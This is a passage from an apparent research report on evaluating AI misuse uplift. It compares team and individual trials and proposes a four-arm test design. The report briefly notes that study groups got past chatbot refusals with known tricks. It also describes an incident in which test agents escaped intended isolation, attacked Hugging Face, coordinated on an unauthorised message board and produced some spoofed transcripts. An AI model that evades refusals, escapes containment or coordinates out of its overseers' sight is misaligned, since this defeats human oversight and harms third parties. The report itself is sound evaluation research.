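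Mouton and colleagues are more careful in their report, where they state that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". But they write that planning a biological attack "is beyond the capability frontier" of the 2023 models, which is a strong conclusion to draw from eight main cells with AI.

Walsh would also have liked a systematic comparison of why plans failed. Two plans can both score 3 out of 9 for different reasons, and knowing those reasons could help defenders decide what to protect. It would also help researchers studying teams tell whether a plan failed because nobody in the cell knew something, or because one member knew it but the person writing that part didn't (process loss).

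*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) also notes that every team that had a model had internet access too. How well a team could plan with AI alone is therefore unknown. This gap matters less for a threat assessment, since most attackers who can use a commercial model can also use a search engine.

None of these criticisms is about the lack of lone participants. RAND was testing whether AI helps teams, so a control arm of teams was the right choice. To find out whether teams do better than individuals, RAND would also have had to give the four scenarios to people working alone.

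### One hour at MIT, six hours at Meta

The other team tests were much shorter. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Students without scientific training and their instructors formed three groups of three or four. They had one hour to see whether chatbots would help non-experts cause a pandemic.

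Each group shared one computer for the chatbots, although members could search the web on their own devices. This arrangement is a little like Boko Haram's AI units, but it limits the group to one line of chatbot questions at a time.

The groups' findings overlapped only partly. The chatbots led all three groups to the same two candidate pathogens, but two other pathogens each came up in only one group. Two groups used known tricks to get past occasional refusals, while the third met no refusals. Watching only one group would have given an incomplete picture of what the chatbots would discuss.

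Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them. Their evidence is too weak to support that forecast. The exercise had no control arm, so it can't show whether the groups would have learned the same things from a search engine. Nobody tried to carry out the advice, and the participants had already heard experts discuss biological risks. Soice and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise was qualitative and lacked detailed records. It is best read as a demonstration that chatbots in 2023 would discuss such topics with amateurs.

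In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported a controlled study in which pairs of people with low or moderate skill had six hours to plan a chemical or biological attack. Some pairs had Llama 3 and the internet, and the others had only the internet. Meta concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk. This result, too, applies to models that Meta has since replaced.

A six-hour session gives a pair 12 person-hours, a twentieth of the time a RAND cell could use. Pairs may also be a poor choice for studying teamwork. In code-breaking experiments by Laughlin and colleagues, only groups of three or more gained from working together. Planning an attack is a very different task, so pairs might gain from teamwork there, but an evaluator can't assume that a test with two people will show what a larger group could do.

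### A study of 527 "red teams"

Anyone searching for large team tests is likely to come across a study from July 2026 with 527 "red teams". Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested an unreleased model in all four CBRN domains. But each red team was one person. Their conclusion refers to the same 527 as participants, and the procedure describes individuals filling in their own plans. (The group sizes in the results add up to 531, a small discrepancy that they don't explain.)

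The study by Gupta and colleagues, researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, is one of the largest on lone participants. Using one person to represent each adversary was sensible, because the scenarios involved a lone attacker with $7,500 in three domains and a smuggler with $75,000 in the nuclear one. But calling each participant a "red team" is confusing, especially in a table that lists the study's 527 red teams alongside RAND's 15 cells. RAND's cells contained 45 people, so its sample was about a twelfth of the size in people, rather than the thirty-fifth a reader would get by comparing cells with red teams.

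The participants had little expertise. In three of the domains, they had to have taken at least one relevant college-level course but not finished a degree in the subject. The nuclear domain had no minimum requirement. Gupta and colleagues divided the participants into three groups.

| Group | First day, six hours | Second day, four hours |
|---|---|---|
| A | Wrote a plan with the internet | Revised the plan with the model |
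| B | Wrote a plan with the internet | Did not take part |
| C | Wrote a plan with the model | Did not take part |

Comparing group C with everyone who worked without the model on the first day measures what Gupta and colleagues call *generative uplift*, the help the model gives with writing a plan from scratch. Comparing group A's plans before and after the second day is meant to measure *revisionist uplift*, the help it gives with improving an existing plan.

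The second comparison has a serious weakness, because nobody returned on the second day without the model. Group A had four more hours as well as the model, and people usually improve a draft if they get more time, so the study can't separate the two effects. A fourth group that revised its plans using only the internet would have solved the problem and provided rare evidence on how much a second session helps.

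Technical and operational experts scored the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model. To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale in both comparisons. Only the radiological domain met that standard, most clearly in the technical quality of plans written from scratch. The chemical plans improved somewhat operationally when revised, but did not improve technically. The biological and nuclear plans showed no material improvement. Gupta and colleagues report that in a retest, after further safety training and better content filtering, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

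The experts also estimated each plan's chance of delivering the weapon or, in the nuclear case, the material. The averages for plans made with the model differ.

| Domain | Technical experts: written with the model | Technical experts: revised with the model | Operational experts: written with the model | Operational experts: revised with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 12% | 11% | 17% | 28% |
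| Biological | 7% | 7% | 21% | 29% |
| Radiological | 28% | 17% | 21% | 28% |
| Nuclear | 8% | 9% | 14% | 14% |

People who revised a plan had ten hours in total, compared with six for people who used the model from the start. In three domains, the operational experts gave the revised plans better odds. The technical experts saw almost no difference, except that they preferred the radiological plans written with the model from the start. This may be because extra time helps with practical arrangements, while people who start with a poor technical idea tend to keep it. These results are only averages of guesses about plans that nobody carried out, and Gupta and colleagues don't report a significance test for this comparison.

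The study dealt with the shortage of time partly through its scoring. Under the guidelines, experts were to keep in mind that a real adversary might have weeks or months to prepare, and not to penalise a plan for using brief bullet points if its author could probably have supplied the details. This is a reasonable allowance for writing speed, but it can't correct for what the participants would have learned in those weeks or the mistakes they would have found.

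The data could still show whether different people tend to be good at different stages of a plan. For each stage, the experts had to assume that the earlier stages had succeeded, and everyone in a domain worked on the same scenario. Researchers could therefore form nominal teams on paper by pooling the stage scores of randomly chosen participants, then measure how much the best available combination improves as teams grow. Some combinations would be unrealistic, because one person's second stage might not fit another's first, but the analysis would take little work.

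### Newer trials have mostly tested individuals

Unlike RAND, developers have recently assessed participants individually rather than in teams. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a biology trial that compared the company's Beam model with a rival, Kimi K3, and scored its 20 participants individually. The 2026 trial in which Anthropic's models helped PhD-level biologists write protocols also compared individuals with and without AI. No developer or government institute seems to have published a team trial since RAND's.

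Participants in laboratory studies have also worked alone. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which ten participants each worked through a three-day sequence of tasks and could make a second attempt. Half had ChatGPT and the internet, and half had only the internet. One more person succeeded with ChatGPT than without it, a difference far too small to interpret. The Active Site trial was much longer and larger, but its participants also worked alone.

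Researchers have practical reasons to test individuals rather than teams. A team of three takes three people's time and still produces only one plan. RAND's 45 participants produced 15 plans, only 12 of which counted towards its main result. A developer that has to test a model in the weeks before release may not have time for a seven-week exercise. It is also harder to make teams alike, as RAND found. But these reasons don't make results from individuals any more informative about groups.

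### No test compares teams with individuals

The table lists the team tests first, then tests of individuals that ran over several days or could be mistaken for team tests.

| Test | People working together | Sessions and time | Assigned roles | Control arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nth Country Experiment | Two or three | Many, over almost three years | None reported | None |
| Mouton and colleagues | Three | Seven weeks, up to 80 hours each | Suggested mix of skills | Internet only |
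| Soice and colleagues | Three or four | One hour | None reported | None |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Two | Six hours | None reported, but skill levels set | Internet only |
| Gupta and colleagues | One | Six hours, plus four for one group | Not applicable | Internet only, on the first day |
| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | One | Three days per attempt, up to two attempts | Not applicable | Internet only |
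| Hong and colleagues (Active Site) | One | 39 sessions over eight weeks | Not applicable | Internet only |

Only RAND's study combined teams, several weeks and a control arm. None of the tests gave the same task to teams and to people working alone, so they can't show how much testing individuals understates a group's absolute capability. Researchers would need to test both teams and individuals, with and without AI, to find out whether testing individuals also understates uplift.

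Comparing OpenAI's early biology study with RAND's does not show whether teamwork makes a difference. OpenAI tested 100 people individually, RAND tested teams, and neither found a significant effect of AI. OpenAI scored how accurately people found particular pieces of information, while RAND scored the viability of whole plans, so the individuals and teams could have differed greatly in ability without this being visible in the results. Both studies also measured uplift, the improvement due to AI, which can be close to zero for teams and individuals alike even if the teams produce much better plans.

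## Does AI help a team more than it helps a lone person?

Researchers who study office work have compared teams with lone people, both with and without AI, which misuse testing has not done. Their experiment helps show whether AI makes a bigger difference to a group than to one person.

AI may help a team more than a lone person if teammates can catch the model's mistakes and try several of its suggestions at once. AI and colleagues would then be *complements*, meaning that each makes the other more useful, and tests of individuals would understate a group's uplift. But AI may also be a *substitute* for colleagues, for example by writing code that a lone biologist would otherwise need a programmer to write. In that case, tests of individuals would overstate a group's uplift.

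Researchers subtract the lone person's uplift from the team's. The difference, called an *interaction*, is positive if AI helps teams more and negative if it helps individuals more.

### Product ideas at Procter & Gamble

In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company, to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Of these, 776 completed all the surveys. Each pair had one member from research and development and one from the commercial side, and most partners didn't know each other well.

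In a one-day online workshop in mid-2024, participants worked on real problems from their own business units. Each person or pair came up with five ideas, chose one and developed it into a proposal. Those with AI used GPT-4 or GPT-4o after an hour of training. Experts scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing which had involved AI.

The table gives average quality in standard deviations above the average for lone people without AI. The last column is calculated from the published differences.

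| | Proposals | Average quality | Proposals in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, no AI | 154 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Pair, no AI | 115 | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair with AI | 126 | 0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did at least as well on average as two people without it. AI raised the average by 0.37 for people working alone but only 0.15 for pairs, which suggests that AI partly replaced the second person.

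The difference between those two gains is much less certain than the gain for individuals. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard errors, runs from 0.55 smaller for pairs than for individuals to 0.10 larger. The 550 proposals weren't enough to show which gain is larger, because estimating the difference between two gains takes far more data than estimating one.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that about 60% of the lone person's gain came from AI doing what a teammate would otherwise do, though they call this split indicative. Another possible explanation is that many participants kept more than three quarters of GPT-4's text in their proposals. If a pair and a lone person both submit mostly GPT-4's sentences, they will get similar scores however well the pair works together.

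However, AI raised a pair's chance of writing a proposal in the top 10% by 5.5 percentage points, compared with 1.9 points for a lone person. For a threat assessment, the best proposals may matter more than the average one, because an attacker needs only one workable plan. But only 51 proposals reached the top 10%, so the difference between pairs and lone people could easily be due to chance.

### Who was missing from the team

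If AI substitutes for colleagues, it should help most when a team lacks the expertise the task needs. Dell'Acqua and colleagues separated people who regularly develop new products from people who don't, and counted a pair as experienced if at least one member was. These are the gains from AI in each case, again in standard deviations.

| | One person | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| No regular experience of product development | 0.32 | 0.31 |
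| Regular experience | 0.43 | 0.09 |

Inexperienced pairs gained as much from AI as inexperienced individuals did. Pairs with an experienced member gained much less. This is consistent with substitution, but the subgroups are small, so the estimates are rough. If the pattern is real, a test of lone novices may give about the right uplift for a group of novices but overstate it for a group that includes a specialist.

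AI also changed what people proposed. When people worked alone without AI, researchers favoured technical ideas and commercial staff favoured commercial ones. This difference disappeared with AI. Pairs without AI also tended to submit clearly technical or commercial proposals, probably because one member dominated, while pairs with AI submitted more balanced ones. AI may therefore reduce the process loss caused by one member dominating a team, while also making the team less necessary.

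### Two people didn't choose better than one

The complement hypothesis relies partly on teammates checking what the model produces, and the Procter & Gamble study found little sign of this. Pairs without AI picked the best of their own five ideas about half the time. People with AI, whether alone or in pairs, did so only about 37% of the time. Choosing at random would give 20%. The proposals made with AI were still better because people had better ideas to choose from.

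Product ideas are hard to check, since nobody can quickly prove that a new kind of nappy will sell. This result may therefore not carry over to work with clear tests, such as programming, where people can run the code to check it.

Two people could also work separately and keep the better proposal, as a nominal team would. If scores follow a bell curve, the better of two proposals would average about 0.56 without AI and 0.85 with it, well above the 0.24 and 0.39 that real pairs achieved. These estimates are too high, because they assume that someone can reliably identify the better proposal and that the judges' scores contain no noise. But adding a second person to one person with AI raised the average score by only 0.02, so even a modest ability to tell good proposals from bad would have made working separately the better choice.

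### Replacing a colleague with an AI agent

*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025), a larger experiment, tested substitution more directly. It randomly paired 2,234 people with either another person or an AI agent, a model that can take actions by itself. The pairs had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could write, edit and choose images as a human partner could, but it couldn't submit the finished ads.

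People paired with an AI agent made 50% more ads each, with higher-rated text but lower-rated images. Ju and Aral ran a sample of the ads on X, where people saw them almost five million times. Ads made with and without an agent performed about equally well.

The 50% figure is per person, so a human pair still made about a third more ads than one person with an agent. This suggests that the agent replaced part of a colleague's output, but even that isn't certain because nobody in the experiment worked without a human or AI partner. Someone working alone might also have made more ads than each member of a human pair, by avoiding the discussion. Without people working alone for comparison, the experiment can't show whether AI helps teams more than individuals.

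### When everyone asks the same model

Ju and Aral also found that ads made with the agent had more similar text, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues report the same for proposals written with AI. This matters because much of a group's advantage over a lone person comes from its members failing for different reasons. If they all ask the same model, they may all get the same bad advice.

In the earlier invented example, a person succeeds 10% of the time without AI and 20% with it. Suppose the model gives sound advice on half of all projects, where people succeed 40% of the time, and wrong advice on the other half, where they always fail. One person's overall chance is still 20%, but a group's chance is very different.

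| | One person | At least one of five people |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10% | 41% |
| With AI, if failures are independent | 20% | 67% |
| With AI, if everyone gets the same bad advice | 20% | 46% |

The lone person's uplift is 10 points in both cases. The group's is 26 points if its members fail independently but only 5 if they share the model's mistakes. An evaluator who tests only individuals can't distinguish these cases without also examining why people failed. A group can reduce the risk of shared mistakes by using several models or by having one member work without AI. A lone person can also use several models.

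### A hacking contest with 1,078 teams

Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, held the NeuroGrid contest in November 2025. Over 72 hours, teams tried to solve 36 security puzzles. The company's March 2026 report, *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, compares 958 human-only teams with 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision.

Teams with AI solved puzzles at 3.2 times the rate of teams without it. The ratio fell to 2.3 among the top 10% of each group and 1.69 among the top 5%. The best team without AI solved all 36 puzzles, while the best team with AI solved 32.

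Hack The Box got the 3.2 figure by calculating a ratio for each puzzle and averaging the ratios, so a puzzle that 1% of human-only teams and 6% of AI teams solved would count as a sixfold advantage. More than half of the human-only teams solved nothing, compared with about a quarter of the AI teams. Among teams that solved at least one puzzle, the average solve rates were 27% with AI and 16% without it, a ratio of 1.7. Much of the 3.2 advantage therefore seems to come from human-only teams that solved nothing.

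Teams also chose whether to enter with AI. People who connect agents to a contest are probably keener and more technical than the average entrant, and might have done better even without AI. Hack The Box's report doesn't describe any random assignment, although the company calls the contest a controlled comparison. The company also has a commercial interest in the results, since the report recommends more training.

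The advantage shrinks partly because there were only 36 puzzles. A team that can already solve 60% of them can't improve by a factor of more than 1.67, however good its AI is. The rest of the decline may be further evidence that AI helps less when a team is already skilled.

Even the effect on speed is unclear. Hack The Box reports that, among all teams that solved puzzles, those with AI were 43% faster, but Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that they were slightly slower on average. In both accounts, the best teams with AI were several times faster than the best without it.

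NeuroGrid is evidence that AI use is associated with better results in hacking contests, especially among weaker entrants. The report's biggest gap for comparing teams with individuals is that it doesn't give team sizes, so we can't tell whether a team of five gained more from AI than a person competing alone.

### From office work to attacks

The Procter & Gamble experiment has the best design of the three. Its most useful finding for misuse testing is that AI can give a group less uplift than an individual, so tests of lone people don't necessarily understate the uplift to groups. But malicious groups differ from pairs of office workers in ways that could make their uplift larger or smaller.

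The judges at Procter & Gamble also rated each proposal's feasibility and found no significant difference between the conditions, even though AI improved the proposals' overall quality. Other departments can fix the practical problems with a product idea later, but an attack plan that can't be carried out is worthless, so the gain in overall quality may exaggerate how much the same help would benefit an attacker.

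Refusals are likely to make AI more of a complement to teamwork for malicious groups. The request to GPT-4 about nappies was harmless, but an attacker may need to know how to get a useful answer from a model that tends to refuse. A lone attacker has to learn this, while in a group one person can learn it and pass the answers on, as Boko Haram's AI units did.

However, each extra conspirator might reveal the plan, so an attacker concerned about secrecy could prefer the model to a human colleague even if the colleague would do the job better.

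The experiments are also much too short to cover the main advantages of organised groups. Participants worked for 40 minutes or a day, so they didn't have to recover from a failed experiment, replace a member who left or hand over months of notes. NeuroGrid ran for three days, but it consisted of separate puzzles. All the human teams in the two experiments were pairs.

### One engineer and 64 agents

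The Procter & Gamble experiment used a chatbot that responded to questions. One person can now run many agents at once, which looks more like managing a staff than consulting a colleague.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner used AI to translate Bun, the tool he created for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language into another. He estimated that translating its 535,496 lines of code would take a small team of engineers a full year. In May 2026 he did it in 11 days, using about 50 automated workflows run by an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude.

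The workflows divided the labour much as a company would. One agent translated a file, two others looked for mistakes without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and another made the corrections. At one stage 64 agents worked in parallel. They followed written guides that Sumner had prepared with the model, so a new agent could pick up the project without having seen the earlier work.

Coordination was a problem here too. Within two minutes of starting on the full set of files, agents ran commands that set aside or threw away each other's unsaved changes. Sumner had the rules changed and split the agents into four groups with separate copies of the code. This is a familiar kind of process loss, although a manager could hardly have reorganised 64 people so quickly.

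There is some outside evidence that the new code works. Willison (2026), a programmer, found an unreleased version of Bun in his copy of Anthropic's coding tool, which supports Sumner's claim that the company was already using the translation.

Still, Sumner had advantages that most people working alone lack. He had written the original version of Bun, he works at Anthropic, and he had early access to its model. His team had also built a test suite with a million checks, so the agents could quickly check whether the translated code behaved like the old code. Few projects have such complete tests, and an attacker trying something new wouldn't have them. The year of work he saved is his own estimate, and no second team translated the code by hand for comparison.

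A person set up the organisation in Sumner's project, but agents have also organised themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they coordinated over several days on a shared message board that nobody had authorised. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages, and found that 700 agents took part in the attack.

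The incident is good evidence that agents can share findings and work towards a common goal without a person assigning tasks. It is weaker evidence that coordination made them more capable, since nobody ran the same 1,200 agents without the message board. It also provides little evidence about what a lone attacker could do, because few individuals could pay for that many agents or get access to OpenAI's most capable ones.

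### Does headcount still measure organisation?

Sumner belongs in the lowest tier of Zhang's scale of organisational capacity by headcount, but his agents had defined roles, central direction, written records and parallel lines of work, which Zhang associates with much larger groups. For work done entirely on computers, evaluators can still use Zhang's list of properties if they count what the agents do, but they can no longer rely on his headcounts.

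Zhang rates organisational capacity and financial capacity as separate attributes, but agents make them harder to tell apart, because someone who can pay for more agents can now buy some specialisation and parallel work. An evaluator who describes a lone attacker with a large budget may unintentionally be describing something close to an organisation.

Headcount remains informative for projects that involve physical work, because they still need enough people. Agents can't keep cells alive over a weekend, collect a delivery or rent a building, and most people in the Active Site trial failed to complete the bench work. Having more people also makes a project harder to stop. If the police arrest one member of a group of five, the other four may carry on, whereas arresting a person who works with 50 agents probably ends the project.

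A lone attacker who uses AI agents has fewer human accomplices who might talk. But unless the attacker runs the model on private hardware, the company that provides it may notice what the agents are doing, as Anthropic did in the espionage case. It isn't obvious which risk of discovery is bigger.

### Could agents stand in for human teams in a test?

If agents can work as a team, evaluators might use them in place of human participants, which would avoid much of the recruiting and waiting that an exercise like RAND's requires. Evaluators could run a group of agents hundreds of times, changing only its size or who may talk to whom, and compare each group with the same number of agents working separately. Agents have already competed as teams in a contest that Hack The Box held in April 2025. Five of the eight AI-agent teams solved 19 of the 20 puzzles, according to CyLab Academy's *Skill or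 Shortcut*, though the best of them finished just outside the top 20 among 403 human teams.

A test with teams of AI agents can be quite realistic for hacking and other computer work, because real attackers increasingly leave that work to agents. But it measures absolute capability. Evaluators can't use it to estimate how much AI would help a human team, because a team of AI agents can't be tested without AI for comparison.

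Agents are also poor stand-ins for people who struggle to use a model's advice. On the virology troubleshooting test, newer models working alone scored about twice as high as novices with AI, so an evaluator who used those models to play the novices would have badly overestimated the novices' performance. Using agents to simulate a mixed team of people could instead underestimate the team, because agents built on the same model are likely to share its blind spots. A fifth copy of the model may add much less than a fifth person with different training.

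Agents also don't reproduce how people behave in a secret group. They don't fear arrest or leave after a quarrel, and instructing one to act disloyal would show only how the model portrays disloyalty.

The Hugging Face incident began in a test whose agents were supposed to be isolated, so an evaluator who deliberately lets agents cooperate needs containment that would hold against the whole group. A test of teamwork also needs independent records of who did what, because the agents' own account may be wrong. According to noze, METR's investigators found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed.

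## How can a multi-session, multi-person test be set up?

To find out whether AI makes a bigger difference to groups than to individuals, an evaluator needs teams and lone participants in the same experiment, working for several weeks. Researchers have published advice on most parts of such an experiment, though nearly all of it assumes that participants work alone.

As a harmless example with illustrative numbers, suppose participants have eight weeks to build a weather station from loose electronic parts, run it outdoors for seven days and match the readings of a professional instrument. They need skills in electronics, programming and measurement, as well as some organisation, and parts take days to arrive. This is a reasonable stand-in for a long technical project in general, but a real misuse test would need a proxy task closer to the skills the developer is worried about.

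### Describe the attacker first

The evaluator starts with the threat actor profile, because most later choices depend on it. The imagined group might look like this in Zhang's tiers.

| Attribute | Tier | What it settles in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Basic: uses existing interfaces | An ordinary chatbot, with no changes to the model |
| Prior domain knowledge | Aware: knows concepts, can follow protocols | Each member has taken a course in one relevant subject |
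| Organisational capacity | Specialized: defined roles | Each member starts with one function |
| Operational infrastructure | General: publicly available resources | Hobbyist tools, no university workshop |
| Financial capacity | Low: $1,000 to $50,000 | $2,000 per team for parts |
| Time horizon | Sustained: one to six months | Eight weeks |

A group of four is in the Specialized tier only because of its assigned roles, so applying the results to an organisation of thirty would be a guess.

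Zhang advises evaluators to match their *elicitation*, the effort to draw out the model's abilities, to the attacker's technical skill. Participants who represent a Basic attacker would use a normal chat window. An Expert attacker can alter a model's weights, so testing one would require a modified model or someone able to make one.

Attackers may also know things that volunteers don't. Zhang suggests giving participants this knowledge as prepared subtasks, so that they don't fail at a step the real attacker could do without AI. In a team, only the member who would have the knowledge should get it. If everyone gets it, nobody has to pass it on, and the test leaves out one of the difficulties of teamwork.

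*Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents*, RAND's 2026 work on AI systems that carry out scientific tasks, similarly warns that the meaning of a result depends on design choices evaluators often leave unstated. Zhang concludes from it that evaluators should specify the level and field of the participants' expertise and the resources they have.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree that their evaluations should elicit a model's capabilities as well as realistic misusers could. This duty mainly concerns techniques such as better prompts, added tools and fine-tuning. The code doesn't specify how many people should take part in a test or how long it should last, so it leaves open whether one skilled tester is enough when the misuser is a group.

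The evaluator should also decide in advance how to interpret the results. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, under which developers would state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. A team test needs one such statement for absolute capability and another for uplift. In the weather-station test, the evaluator might write that the capability is present if at least a quarter of the teams with AI finish, and that the uplift is material if their completion rate is at least 15 percentage points higher than that of teams without AI.

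The plan should allow for the possibility that AI makes people perform worse. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support. Participants who follow a model's bad wiring advice could do worse than those who read the manual.

### Four arms

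The full design has four arms.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 80 people | 80 people |
| Working in teams of four | 20 teams (80 people) | 20 teams (80 people) |

All 320 people get the same hours, 16 sessions of four hours each. (Whether 20 teams per arm are enough is a matter of statistical power.)

The arms also need the same mix of skills. The evaluator recruits 80 people from each of four backgrounds (electronics, programming, measurement and project organisation) and randomly assigns 20 from each background to each arm. Every team gets one person from each background. The evaluator also groups the participants who work alone into nominal teams, on paper, by the same rule. Otherwise, real teams might beat nominal teams only because their members had more varied skills.

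Each person also gets the same $500 for parts and the same token budget. Four people working alone therefore cost as much as a team of four, but the team can pool its money to buy one good sensor instead of four cheap ones. This is a real advantage of working together, so the evaluator should allow it.

A lone participant could instead get a whole team's 256 hours. At two sessions a week, this would take 32 weeks, which is probably too long for a test meant to inform a release.

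If the budget covers only two arms, the developer can compare teams with and without AI to measure how much AI helps teams. Alternatively, it can compare teams and lone participants who all have AI, to see whether results from lone participants understate what teams can achieve with the model. Testing whether uplift differs between teams and lone participants requires all four arms.

### Recruiting people and dividing the work

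*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 researchers who have experience of uplift studies, on subjects from biosecurity to law. Misuse studies usually use students, professionals or domain experts as stand-ins for attackers, though their motives differ from an attacker's. Some participants are also too expensive to recruit, so one interviewee studied legal work with law students instead of practising lawyers.

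The profile limits how far an evaluator can go in this direction. To represent a graduate researcher who turns to terrorism, Zhang would recruit people with doctoral training rather than second-year undergraduates. Testing teams makes such recruitment harder. If every team needs a scarce specialist, every nominal team needs one too, so the weather-station design would need 80 specialists.

Participants' skill with AI matters too. An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner would probably show little uplift, but might do well after six months of learning to use the tools. Researchers deal with this by testing people's AI skills in advance, training them, or dividing them by experience before randomising. A team's average skill may matter less than that of its best user, since one person can ask the questions for everyone. The evaluator should therefore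 record each member's score and how often they use the model.

Zhang recommends dividing labour among participants when a test represents an organised group. The evaluator can assign roles, so that every team starts with the structure in the profile, or let each team divide the work itself. The second option also tests whether people can organise themselves, but some teams won't, and their results will apply to a less organised attacker.

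A compromise between fixed and flexible roles suits the weather-station test. One member plans and buys parts, one builds the circuit, one writes the software and one checks the readings. From the fifth session, they may swap jobs if they record the change. AI could make swapping worthwhile, because a model that writes most of the software frees the programmer to help with the measurements. In the Procter & Gamble experiment, AI helped people work outside their specialism, and rigid roles would have hidden that benefit.

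In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the Los Alamos researchers suggest that paying participants could imitate an attacker's motivation, but they warn against sums large enough to be coercive and worry about attracting people who care mostly about the money. The weather-station test could pay everyone for their hours and add a modest bonus for a working station, with the same amount per person in every arm. A shared bonus may tempt some members to let the others do the work, as can happen in real groups.

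### Warm-up, sessions and handovers

The weather-station test uses its first two sessions for the warm-up that Zhang recommends, leaving 14 for the project.

The warm-up has to be the same length in every arm. People with AI practise with the chatbot, while the others practise searching for technical documents. Everyone then builds a simple battery-powered light, alone or with their team. The build gives teams a chance to find out who is good at what before the timed work starts.

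Two sessions a week leave time for deliveries and for slow tests to run. Between sessions, the evaluator locks the workshop and closes the project accounts, because if some teams also worked every evening, nobody would know how many hours of work the results represent. People will still think about the problem at home.

At the end of each session, everyone, including people working alone, writes a short note on what they tried, what happened and what should come next. Writing notes may help people think, and if only the teams did it, this benefit would look like a benefit of teamwork.

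### What teammates may share

Members of a weather-station team may tell each other anything but may not talk to other teams. Paskov and colleagues use the term *spillover* for AI's effects reaching other participants indirectly, for example through shared strategies. Ordinary uplift studies try to prevent it. In a team study, the evaluator wants to observe teammates sharing the model's advice, but sharing it with another team ruins the comparison. Twenty teams in one workshop would overhear each other, so they need separate rooms or time slots.

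To represent a cell in hiding, an evaluator could restrict communication further, for example by making members send everything through the coordinator. Such a cell is a different adversary from an open team. With 20 teams per arm, it is better to test only one of the two, because results averaged over both would not describe either accurately.

Replacing a team member halfway through is harder to include in the test, although it would be realistic because real groups lose people. A lone participant's project ends when they leave, so replacement would disrupt only the teams and make the main comparison, between teams and lone participants, hard to interpret. Swapping members between teams would require fewer recruits, but each newcomer would know what their previous team had discovered.

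The weather-station test avoids this by changing the teams only after the main scores are final, so the comparison with lone participants isn't affected. Each team then loses one member and gets a newcomer who has done only the warm-up. The evaluator swaps one of the station's sensors for a different type, and the team has two more sessions to get the station working again. Teams with good notes should have an easier time. This addition takes 1,600 person-hours, including the newcomers' warm-up.

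### One model for eight weeks

AI companies often change their products, so the model may change during a trial that lasts several weeks. Someone preparing a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues in an interview that what was supposedly the same model had begun to refuse many more requests. The earlier version was no longer available.

If the AI tool changes for everybody at once, the evaluator can still compare the arms, but the results apply to a changing product. A change that reaches only some participants is a bigger problem because participants no longer all have the same tool. Staggered schedules make this more likely, although they are also one way to keep participants apart. In the weather-station test, both AI arms therefore run during the same eight weeks and are kept apart by using different rooms.

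The safest way to keep the model from changing during the test is to use a fixed version, which the developer guarantees not to alter or the evaluator downloads and runs on its own computers. The evaluator should also fix the standing instructions, content filters and connected tools. A real group would switch if a better model came out in the fifth week, so a fixed model may understate what that group could do over a long project. But a developer deciding whether to release a particular model needs results for that model.

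With teams, the evaluator must also decide whether the model can draw on what other members have asked. If members have separate histories, all four may have to explain the project from the beginning, whereas a shared history lets the software engineer ask the model what the electronics person has already tried. Either setting can fit a profile, but all teams with AI need the same one. The teams without AI should have a searchable shared folder, because otherwise the measured uplift will include the benefit of keeping joint notes.

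A profile should also specify whether the content filters are on. Developers should test safeguards against activity spread over several users, separately from measuring capability. RAND has similarly called for detection systems that can spot a warning pattern in actions that look harmless individually.

### Keeping AI out of the control arms

A control arm "without AI" is hard to define because much ordinary software now includes AI tools. Paskov and colleagues found that some studies allow the control arm only basic internet search, while others give it human experts or other software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had automatic code completion before they had AI assistants, so even a traditional control arm includes some technology.

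The right control arm depends on the decision the test will inform. If a policy compares a new model with the tools of 2021, the control arm needs search without AI-written answers. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons assumes a world with the best models of 2023, so a control arm for that threshold could reasonably include one of those models.

Once the evaluator has decided on the rules, participants must follow them for eight weeks. An interviewee expected cheating to be a much bigger problem than in drug trials, where people in the control group probably can't get the drug. Anyone in the weather-station test can get a chatbot on their phone.

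Forbidden AI use affects more of the results when participants work in teams, because one person can pass the AI's advice to everyone else on the team. If each person has a 5% chance of using forbidden AI, the evaluator can expect it to affect 5% of the results when participants work alone and about 19% when they work in teams of four.

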